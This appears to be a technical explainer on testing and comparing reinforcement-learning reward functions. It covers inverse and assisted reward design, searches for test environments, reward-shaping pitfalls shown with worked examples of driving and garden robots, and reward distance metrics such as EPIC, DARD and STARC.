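|---|---|---|
| Driving round a track without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a simulated humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 |

Using weaker agents' failures to guide the search works only if the final agent fails in similar ways. That is plausible for failures such as falling over, but less plausible for a reward fault like the flipped Lego block, which only a skilled agent would reveal.

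The tester solves the task under the written reward in each proposed environment, then searches for the environment where the solution has the largest regret by the task metric. Searching for the lowest score would lead to environments where every policy does badly, such as a house with a pallet across the only door. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note a similar problem in training, where an agent trained against the levels with the lowest returns can still learn the wrong goal if even the best possible return is low in some levels.

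Worst-case search also needs a metric that detects the failure. If the designer never thought of lava, the metric probably doesn't cover it, and driving through lava to the goal counts as a success. The tester then needs a way to find which parts of the reward the design environment never tested.

### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses the written reward to work out how likely each possible true reward is, meaning a reward that would fully capture what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for:

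P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the design environment)

The number β expresses how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the written reward is a random pick, and at a high β it is almost always one of the best available. The calculation then has four steps:

1. List candidate true rewards and give each a prior probability.
2. Work out how the agent behaves in the design environment under the written reward, and what that behaviour is worth under each candidate.
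3. For each candidate, compare that value with what the designer could have got by writing other rewards. Without this step, a candidate that assigns a high value to everything would always look likely.
4. Multiply by the prior and rescale, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the posterior.

For example, suppose a garden robot can reach its goal in 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, or in 6 steps on dirt. Each step has a penalty of 1, and the robot takes the dirt route under the designer's reward. Under one candidate for the intended reward, grass has no extra penalty, so the dirt route is worse by 2. Under another, each grass step has an extra penalty of 3, so the dirt route is better by 4. If the designer could have written a reward for either route, and β = 1, the probability of writing the one for the dirt route is 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 under the first candidate and 1/(1 + e⁻⁴)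 = 0.98 under the second. Starting from even odds, the posterior probability that the designer dislikes grass is 0.89.

Now add a weight for lava, which might be −10, 0 or +10 per square. This garden has no lava, so every route crosses 0 lava squares and the lava weight adds nothing to the value of any route. All three weights fit the evidence equally well, and the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. It would make no difference if the designer had happened to write down a number for lava, because that number would not have affected the robot's behaviour either. (If the prior linked lava to grass, so that someone who dislikes one probably dislikes the other, the evidence about grass would shift the odds for lava a little.)

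A tester can use this to find untested features. Suppose a second garden has a 4-step route through one lava square and a 7-step route round it:

| True weight on lava | Prior | Posterior | Value of going through | Value of going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −14 | −7 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −4 | −7 |
| +10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +6 | −7 |

If the written reward leaves out lava, the robot goes straight through it. The table shows only that nothing the designer has done so far determines whether this is wrong.

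Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grid maps. The design map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map was 5 percent lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava across runs. In one version, the robot had a lava detector, but the written reward gave it an arbitrary weight. In another, two sensors always agreed about the terrain on the design map, so any division of the weight between them fitted the evidence. On the test map, one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for these squares, while one that used the posterior went to a target on which both sensors agreed. A tester can apply this by separately varying features that always occurred together in design.

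The other two versions had no lava detector. Instead, the robot observed 50 raw numbers for each square, with a different pattern for each terrain. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the results were about as good as with the detector. When the reward instead used the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, and its output did not include the information that the square was unusual.

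### What caution costs

In the second garden, a robot that maximises average reward over the posterior still goes through the lava, because going through averages −4 over the three candidates and going round averages −7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning, which picks the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −14 for going through and −7 for going round, so the robot goes round.

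The robot goes round the red squares even if they turn out to be harmless, which wastes 3 points, or valuable, which wastes 13. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that such a robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

Risk-averse planning also depends on an arbitrary choice of where to set each feature's zero. Adding the same constant to a feature for every action doesn't change which action has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the designer encodes one of two actions as all zeros, that action scores 0 under every candidate reward function, and a cautious robot takes it unless the other is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by setting the average features from the design map to zero, which makes the robot favour routes like those it took there.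 They chose this setting in a trial on two of the versions they later reported, so those results may slightly overstate the method's performance.

This caution can hide a fault during testing. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will pass a lava test even though its reward has no penalty for lava. The tester should test the written reward as it stands and use the posterior only to decide what to ask the designer.

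### Asking the designer

A reward can miss part of the designer's intent even when every feature was present during design, because it is evidence only of which behaviour the designer thinks is best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy her plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight. Because the program never wrongly picks an overnight flight during this process, she doesn't add a penalty for one, and the program then makes that mistake on the next set of flights.

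In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the program asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that are both wrong because they ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, which indicates that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. In simulations with made-up designers, after about five answers, even small questions chosen at random gave lower regret on new environments than plain inverse reward design, and questions chosen to be informative reduced regret further.

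All these questions concern one environment, though. If it contains no lava, no choice between rewards there will tell the program anything about lava.

### Choosing the next environment

He and Dragan's method, assisted reward design, searches for a new environment to show the designer. The designer writes a reward for the environments seen so far. The method updates its posterior, proposes the environment where the next answer should be most informative, and shows how the car would behave there. The designer then revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. The rule for scoring a proposed environment M is

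gain(M) = H(now) − expected H(after the designer's answer in M)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds removes 1 bit. The three equally likely lava weights amount to 1.58 bits. If the designer always gives the right answer, possible gardens score as follows:

| Proposed garden | Right behaviour if lava is −10 | If 0 | If +10 | Gain |
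|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | Shortest route | Shortest route | Shortest route | 0 bits |
| Every route crosses one lava square | Shortest route | Shortest route | Shortest route | 0 bits |
| Lava on a short cut | Go round | Go through | Go through | 0.92 bits |
| Lava one step off the route | Ignore it | Ignore it | Fetch it | 0.92 bits |

The rule favours gardens where plausible rewards would lead to different actions. The garden where every route crosses lava could be the most dangerous of the four, but the designer would give the same answer there whichever reward was correct.

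Calculating this exactly takes too long, so He and Dragan simplified it. In each round, the method draws 64 environments at random and represents the posterior with 500 sampled rewards, which means solving up to 32,000 planning problems. It looks only one question ahead and, when scoring an environment, assumes that the designer's next reward will be exactly right. Each proposal took about four minutes.

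He and Dragan first tested the information rule with simulated designers whose true reward they knew. The reward was a weighted sum of six features covering speed, effort, lane position, and distance from cars, cones and the edges of the road. They compared the rule with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most "difficult" ones, where the other cars and cones started closest. The information rule led to lower regret in new environments than either alternative. Some of the environments it proposed looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led the car to crash.

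### The study with robotics experts

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards for the driving they preferred. After ten minutes to get to know the features, the experts revised their rewards over four rounds under each of the three ways of choosing environments. There was no true reward to compare with, so He and Dragan counted how often the resulting behaviour failed seven checks:

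- driving above the maximum speed
- driving below the minimum speed, or backwards
- braking, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting another car
- hitting a cone
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging

Rewards written with the information rule led to the fewest failures on average in new environments. The experts also watched and rated how their current reward behaved in each proposed environment, and they rated the behaviour worse in environments chosen with the information rule than in those chosen with the difficulty measure.

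The expert ratings matter because the rule checks miss many faults. In some of the environments the experts rated as the clearest faults, the car broke none of the seven rules, and in several of these it narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating doesn't break the rules either. He and Dragan use this to argue that counting violations would be a poor way to search. But the missed faults also weaken their main result, since fewer violations may not mean fewer near misses. The experts were a few colleagues of the researchers, and the study covered a single driving task.

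*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison with random environments. Its method asks people which of two robot paths they prefer, so they don't have to write a reward. It samples different plausible rewards, plans a path for each, and adjusts the environment to make the pair as informative as possible. For a robot carrying coffee across a table, it rearranges the objects on the table. For a delivery robot, it changes the street surfaces. The researchers told twenty-five people what to prefer, then asked them six questions per task. The figures are median correlations between the learned reward and the true one.

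| Way of choosing the question | Carrying coffee | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen environment, paths from different plausible rewards | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random environments, random paths | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Fixed environment, paths from the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's advantage over random environments was statistically significant for delivery but not for coffee. In simulated delivery tasks, random paths in random environments did better than CRED. These paths didn't have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features, but people found them hard to compare. An informative question helps only if people can answer it, and neither He and Dragan's rule nor CRED's directly measures whether they can.

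### One reward per environment

Once a search has found several awkward environments, the designer normally has to write one reward that works in all of them. A change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment and then combine the results. They treat each reward as independent evidence about one true reward θ, so the probabilities multiply:

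P(θ | all the written rewards) ∝ P(θ) × P(reward 1 | θ, environment 1) × P(reward 2 | θ, environment 2) × …

Thirty people recruited online tried both methods on five grid maps, and another 60 tried them on a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average, led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments, and scored 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. Part of that advantage could have come from the inference rather than the separate rewards, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the same kind of inference to the single rewards. Regret fell, but stayed higher than with separate rewards.

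The gains were smaller in further studies on a wider variety of grid maps, at 25.7 percent less time and 43.6 percent less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. When a map contained only two, there was little to trade off, and when it contained all five, the designer had to solve the whole problem for each map. The saving in time was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

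Participants in these studies saw the path they were supposed to produce, so the studies measured how well people could reproduce a given behaviour. Real designers also have to decide what they want, which might take just as long either way.

Separate rewards can also expose a missing feature. Suppose a designer's reward for one garden makes the robot avoid grass, and the reward for another makes it seek grass out. No fixed weight on grass fits both, and the missing feature may be whether the grass is wet. The calculation won't reveal this, because its last step rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 even if every candidate fits badly. The tester can check by running the combined reward in each original environment and comparing the robot's behaviour with what the designer asked for there.

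### When to use each search

| | Worst-case search | Most informative search |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | The largest regret by the task metric | The answer that would rule out most plausible rewards |
| Needs | A metric that detects the failure | Candidate rewards, a prior, and a designer who can answer |
| Produces | A failure | A question |
| Overlooks | Anything the metric doesn't count | Faults that the designer's answer can't help to locate |

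Searching for the most informative environments suits an early draft of the reward, when the intent still has gaps and the designer is available. Worst-case search suits a reward that is nearly finished, especially if a single failure would be very serious. It makes sense to run them in that order because the designer's answer about lava can become part of the metric.

Worst-case search also doesn't require the tester to know how common each environment will be. If the largest regret in any environment on the list is 0.05, the average regret across the list can't exceed 0.05, however often each environment occurs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training. But the bound of 0.05 holds only if that is the true maximum, and the search may have missed an environment with higher regret.

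If 40 of 100 proposed environments expose a fault, the real failure rate isn't necessarily 40%, because the search may have been good at finding faults. To estimate the real rate, Uesato and colleagues used a risk predictor to draw risky starting conditions more often than they would normally occur, then reduced the weight of those results in proportion. The estimate is correct on average even when the predictor is inaccurate, as long as every condition that could cause a failure has some chance of being drawn.

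A worst-case search may keep returning slight variations on one failure. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a search that avoids this for robots that follow instructions. It keeps an archive of environments, grouped by how the robot's policy responds to them internally, and credits a new one only for causing more failures than similar ones already there. The search tests policies against a given success check, but a tester could group a reward's failures the same way.

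*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) combines the two aims by choosing the feedback that is most informative in the worst case. In the garden with lava on a shortcut, the answer "go round" would remove all 1.58 bits of uncertainty but "go through" would remove only 0.58, so the guaranteed gain is 0.58 bits. This rule makes sense when the tester can ask only one or two questions and needs each answer to be useful.

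### Faults that a search can miss

A search can only return environments that its generator can produce. A generator of gardens that has only grass and dirt, for example, will never produce lava. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared a search that replays sampled mazes with one that also edits them. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, the replay-only search can never test a maze with the cheese elsewhere. The editing search could, but only when its edits were allowed to move the cheese. Rare environments are also easy to miss. With 64 random candidates per round, as in He and Dragan's method, a kind of environment that makes up one in 1,000 has about a 6 percent chance of appearing in a given round.

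The candidate rewards must also include something close to the true one. In most of these methods, the candidates are weighted sums of named features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum would match what the designer wants. The method of He and Dragan lets the designer add a feature partway through and then recalculates its posterior from all the earlier rewards, but the designer has to think of the feature.

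The prior also affects which questions the search selects. Suppose the tester gives lava a 98 percent chance of having a weight of 0, and 1 percent each for −10 and +10. Asking about the garden with lava on a short cut would yield only 0.08 bits on average, while settling the remaining doubt about grass from the first garden would yield 0.49. The search would select the question about grass, even though a mistake about lava could destroy the robot. Entropy measures how uncertain a weight is but not how much harm a wrong value would do, so the tester should ask separately about anything unlikely but disastrous.

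The answer also depends on β. In the first garden, β = 1 gave an 89 percent probability that the designer dislikes grass. With β = 5, the same written reward gives more than 99.99 percent, and the search would hardly ever test grass again. The formula also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random and independent, but most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study shared the habit of scoring states one at a time. If a designer does that in every environment, each revision will seem to confirm the same error. The method still worked when He and Dragan simulated designers much noisier than it assumed, but those designers' errors were random.

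### Help from language models

Since 2024, researchers have tried using language models to supply features or environments that a designer might leave out. ALGAE, the method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), gives a language model a description of the task and two trajectories, one demonstrated by a person and one that scores highest under the current reward. The model proposes a feature that could explain the difference and writes code to measure it. The method then refits the weights and checks the new reward against the demonstrations. This can find a feature that nobody listed, but only if a demonstration shows its effect, so it would miss lava if no demonstration had taken the robot near it.

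In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features whose importance is unclear from demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at very different distances each time, either the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it. In simulation, a language model first removed irrelevant items, such as a fork and an apple, from a list of eight features. The robot then told the user which of the remaining features it was unsure about and asked for new demonstrations.

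In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made the reward worse by 0.018, and first showing what the robot would do made it worse by 0.016. These differences are small. The robot also always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it, and the calculation gave the named feature extra weight only in the naming condition. The study therefore supports telling people what is unclear, but it doesn't test whether the robot can identify the unclear feature itself. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which pairs of trajectories people should compare. It too starts from a list of candidate features, which may come from a language model.

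*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses a vision-language model to choose which parts of an object's shape to alter, then tests whether a robot can still handle the object. When the robot had to insert one part into another, the model's choices were better than manual ones at exposing failures in a controller that saw the object's shape, but worse for a controller that received only numerical readings. This, too, tests policies rather than rewards.

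A simpler way to use a language model is to ask it what else a garden robot might come across. The list would probably include ponds, hoses and hedgehogs. The tester can add these to the generator and to the candidate features, with a prior wide enough that the search will produce questions about them. The output might also suggest that the robot should avoid hedgehogs, but the tester should still ask the designer.

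## Checking a reward function without training an agent

Searching for environments that expose faults in a reward function can require solving thousands of planning problems. A tester can catch some faults much earlier, using only the written reward function and a few imagined runs.

### A crash compared with a parked car

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the reviewers had to ask the other research teams for the missing details.

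One check compares a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a run in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rank the parked car higher. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those, including one for a racing game where a crash matters less, gave the crash a higher return. For example, the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck. On a 1 km trip, crashing halfway earns about 501 points and staying parked earns 0.

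A reward can rank these runs correctly and still make crashes far too cheap. To test for this, Knox and colleagues add a successful trip and calculate the indifference point, which is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

return for parking = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for crashing

One of the two rewards that passed the ranking check was for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume the crossing is about 20 metres long.

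| Run | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Parked until the 20-second time limit | 100 × −0.01 | −1 |
| Successful crossing in 4 seconds | 20 × −0.01 + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway across | 10 × −0.01 − 10 | −10.1 |

Solving −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) gives p = 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. At that value, the car completes about 5.06 crossings per crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash, for a total of 111 metres. A car that crashes less than once every 111 metres therefore gets more reward by driving than by staying parked.

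The strictest of the nine rewards had an indifference point of about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 drives roughly 2,000 times as far between collisions. To match that distance, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

The indifference point also shifts when the environment changes. In the same paper's scenarios with a blocked view, the time limit is 60 seconds, so staying parked gives a total reward of −3 instead of −1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point falls from 111 metres per collision to 47. The unchanged reward therefore makes driving worthwhile at more than twice the crash rate in scenarios where the driver can see less. These figures leave out discounting, as Knox and colleagues do. Applying the discount factor the designers used in training, γ = 0.99,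 raises the 111 metres to about 145.

One objection is that a huge collision penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive, because an agent that drives badly gets more reward by staying parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. If the penalty changes during training, the tester should check the final value.

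A tester may have a record of a trained agent misbehaving but no example of the intended behaviour to compare it with. They can make an example by editing the record just enough to remove the misbehaviour.

Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded both the outcome and behaviour that the designers thought would help achieve it, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Such incentives can backfire in situations the designer didn't consider. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

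### Edits that leave the best policy unchanged

Some changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies the same under any transition probabilities. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, because this multiplies every return by that number too. Another is potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The designer then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′.

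Over a run from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extras add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁))

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is 0 wherever the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect its starting state. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to 0 and the result is the same. The transition probabilities don't appear anywhere in the proof. Ng, Harada and Russell, who published this theorem in 1999, also proved a converse: any added bonus of another form changes the optimal policies for some reward and some transition probabilities.

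An ordinary progress bonus lacks this protection. Suppose a car moves one square per step and can't reverse, the goal is worth 10, and γ = 0.99. The designer adds 1 for each step that brings the car nearer to the goal. This does no harm on a straight road. But suppose the road now has a roundabout of four squares, at distances of 3, 4, 5 and 4 steps from the goal, and the car is at the exit. Each lap takes the car two steps away from the goal and two steps back, so it collects 2 points per lap and ends where it started.

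| Reward | Return for driving to the goal | Return for circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.8 | 0 |
| Goal and progress bonus | 12.8 | 49.5 |
| Goal and potential-based shaping | 12.8 | 3.0 |

In the last row, Φ is minus the distance to the goal. The two steps back towards the exit still earn about 1 each, but the two steps away lose almost as much. No policy can raise its return by looping, and here shaping adds exactly 3 to both options. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people sometimes claim a loop earns no shaping reward at all, which is too strong.

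The terms cancel only if the bonus uses the same γ as the return. Suppose the state next to the goal has a potential of 100 and the goal, which ends the episode, has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, each step spent waiting next to the goal adds a bonus of 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, so waiting forever returns −100. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and a bonus of −100, so it returns −90, which is 10 better than waiting, just as it was without shaping. If the designer leaves γ out of the bonus, waiting returns 0 and entering still returns −90, so the optimal policy never enters the goal. An engineer who changes γ for a new environment therefore has to change it in the bonus too.

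In potential-based reward shaping, the potential has to be 0 at the end of an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step removes the potential the previous step added, but no later step removes what the last step adds. Any potential left at the end would stay in the return and could change which policy is best.

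Bonuses written by language models need the same check. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards don't have the potential-based form, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which run scores highest. A bonus repeated on every step can make longer episodes score higher.

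Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still make a task harder to learn. In a navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Stepping into lava halfway to the goal ends the episode and earns an immediate 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. A step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping adds the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies in the lava, so the optimal policy doesn't change. If an agent trained on this reward keeps dying in the lava, the shaping has interfered with learning but hasn't made the reward invalid.

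### EPIC: a distance that ignores the dynamics

If the tester has a trusted reference reward, they can measure a candidate's distance from it with EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC removes the effects of scaling and shaping, which change the rewards without changing the best policy and would make simple subtraction misleading.

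EPIC first puts each reward R into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. Shaping lowers the reward of every step out of s by Φ(s), so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels that term. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels the Φ(s′) term, and the last average removes any remaining constant. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form.

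EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Checking the reward function directly can reveal a disagreement that doesn't yet affect a trained agent's behaviour. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so it looks fine. If someone blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a three-by-three grid, where two rewards lead to the same route on a dry floor but different routes on a slippery one. The EPIC distance between those rewards is 0.27.

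They also tested whether the distance predicts performance in an unseen environment. In a simulated maze, they measured how far several rewards were from the reference reward, then trained new agents on each one, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns below are calculated with the reference reward.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
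|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance produced good returns in both mazes. This is weaker evidence about changed environments than it seems. No reward in the table did well in the original maze and badly in the new one, so training a new agent in the original maze would have exposed every bad reward in the table.

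Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. It matches the reference reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the measured distance between the two rewards was 0.02. Adding expert moves extended the sample past a wall and raised the distance to 0.40. A tester should therefore sample transitions that a new environment might make common, even if they are rare now.

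Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret that holds under changed transition probabilities:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the reference reward, and K is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that the sample rarely includes. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions and a uniform sample, K can reach 40,000. If all rewards are similar in size, the bound then guarantees nothing unless D is below about 0.000003.

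EPIC also assumes a task that never ends, where adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the optimal policy. In the 30-step corridor, removing the penalty of 1 per step would make it optimal to walk to the goal. But EPIC would put the rewards with and without the penalty at distance 0, because they differ only by a constant at every step. The tester can avoid this by adding an end state where the agent stays forever and receives 0.

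### DARD and STARC: distances for given dynamics

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. Including them makes the distance independent of the environment's dynamics, but a learned reward may give them arbitrary values because it was not trained on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the environment instead.

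In one test, an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls. One reward function matched a shaped version of the reference reward on every possible move and returned random numbers on impossible ones. Its EPIC distance from the reference was 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0. Agents trained on it did at least as well as agents trained on the reference, so DARD was the more useful measure in that environment.

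DARD was less convincing on a simulated robot arm. A reward learned from labels led to an average return of 82, and one learned from preferences led to only 33. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the reference, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD correctly put the better reward closer, at 0.050 against 0.064, but a tester wouldn't expect such a large drop in return from that small a gap. Wulfe and colleagues add that DARD works poorly if neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as they do when time steps are short and the reward is smooth.

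*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further and removes every difference that can't affect how a reward ranks policies in a given environment. Suppose an action sends the agent left or right with equal probability. A reward of 2 for landing on the left and 0 for landing on the right then has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for landing on either side. STARC treats these rewards as equal, while EPIC may not. But if a tilted floor sends the agent left 90 percent of the time, the first reward averages 1.8 and the second still averages 1, so the tester has to compute the distance again.

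STARC metrics first standardise both rewards, then rescale them and measure the distance d between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the candidate reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1, then by the reference reward

return of policy 1 − return of policy 2 ≤ U × (best return − worst return) × d

where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound: some pair of policies always has a loss of at least another constant times the same product. So a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

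EPIC has no such guarantee. Two rewards can give the same large values to impossible moves and small, opposite values to possible ones, so that the best policy under one is the worst under the other. If the shared part varies 100 times as much as the opposite part in canonical form, the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, because ‖R‖ includes the large values on impossible moves. STARC's bound compares the loss with the returns the agent can get, which is usually what a tester wants to know.

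Skalse and colleagues measured how closely each distance tracked regret across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. In a continuous robot-arm task, the STARC estimates put the rewards in a sensible order but were far from the true values. The estimated distance between the reference reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0.

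Which distance measure to use depends on what the tester knows about the new environment. EPIC makes sense when the transition probabilities could change in unknown ways, though a large EPIC distance may come from transitions that never occur. DARD and STARC make sense when the tester has a list of known environments, such as a dry floor and a wet one, and calculates the distance separately for each.

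*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) criticizes the best STARC metrics for requiring an estimate of a policy's long-run value, which can take about as much computation as finding a good policy. For cases where the tester has only a few sampled transitions, the paper uses distances that need less computation, similar to the earlier EPIC and DARD.

### When nobody has a reference reward

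All three distances require a reward that is already known to be right, and designers seldom have one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distances for datasets that come with true rewards, which are mostly benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another, since a result that many methods agree on is more likely to be correct, but the methods may agree because they share a mistake. Comparing a revised reward with the last approved version is a more dependable use of the distances, and it checks whether an edit did more than rescale or shape the reward.

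Since 2025, researchers have also compared rewards with people's rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People rank pairs of runs, and the tester computes the return of each run under the written reward and discount factor. Without ties, the coefficient is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the successful, parked and crashing cars, the CARLA reward orders two pairs correctly and one wrongly, so it scores 0.33. The intersection reward scores the maximum of 1, although it gives a car that crashes every 120 metres a higher return than a parked car. The coefficient can also compare probability distributions over runs, so the tester could catch this flaw by asking people to rank "stay parked" against "drive, and crash once in ten trips".

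Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the coefficient because training agents in their environments would have taken too many resources. They see an advantage in checking how a reward ranks all the runs, not just the best ones. But an agent is trained to find the highest-scoring run, and an error there may barely lower the coefficient. If a reward ranks 100 runs correctly except for putting the worst one first, 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order and the coefficient is still 0.96. The tester should also look at the highest-scoring runs.

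The coefficient also depends on which runs are in the sample. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it to compare five methods of learning rewards for simulated bodies, with results from −0.01 to 0.88. The sampled runs occurred during training, so a high score doesn't cover behaviour that only a new environment would make possible. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the coefficient's use from adjusting rewards by hand to learning them. A designer who uses it to learn a reward would need separate rankings to test that reward.

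*CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar check for rewards that score a robot's behaviour visually. The tester runs the robot's initial policy, scores every run with the candidate reward, and picks out the runs where the robot handled the wrong object. If those runs score higher on average than the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training one policy. It misses any failure that the initial policy never produces.

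### What a learned reward responds to

A tester can also examine the reward function itself. A learned reward function is usually a neural network, which nobody can read line by line. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) was an early attempt to examine such networks with saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect a network's output.

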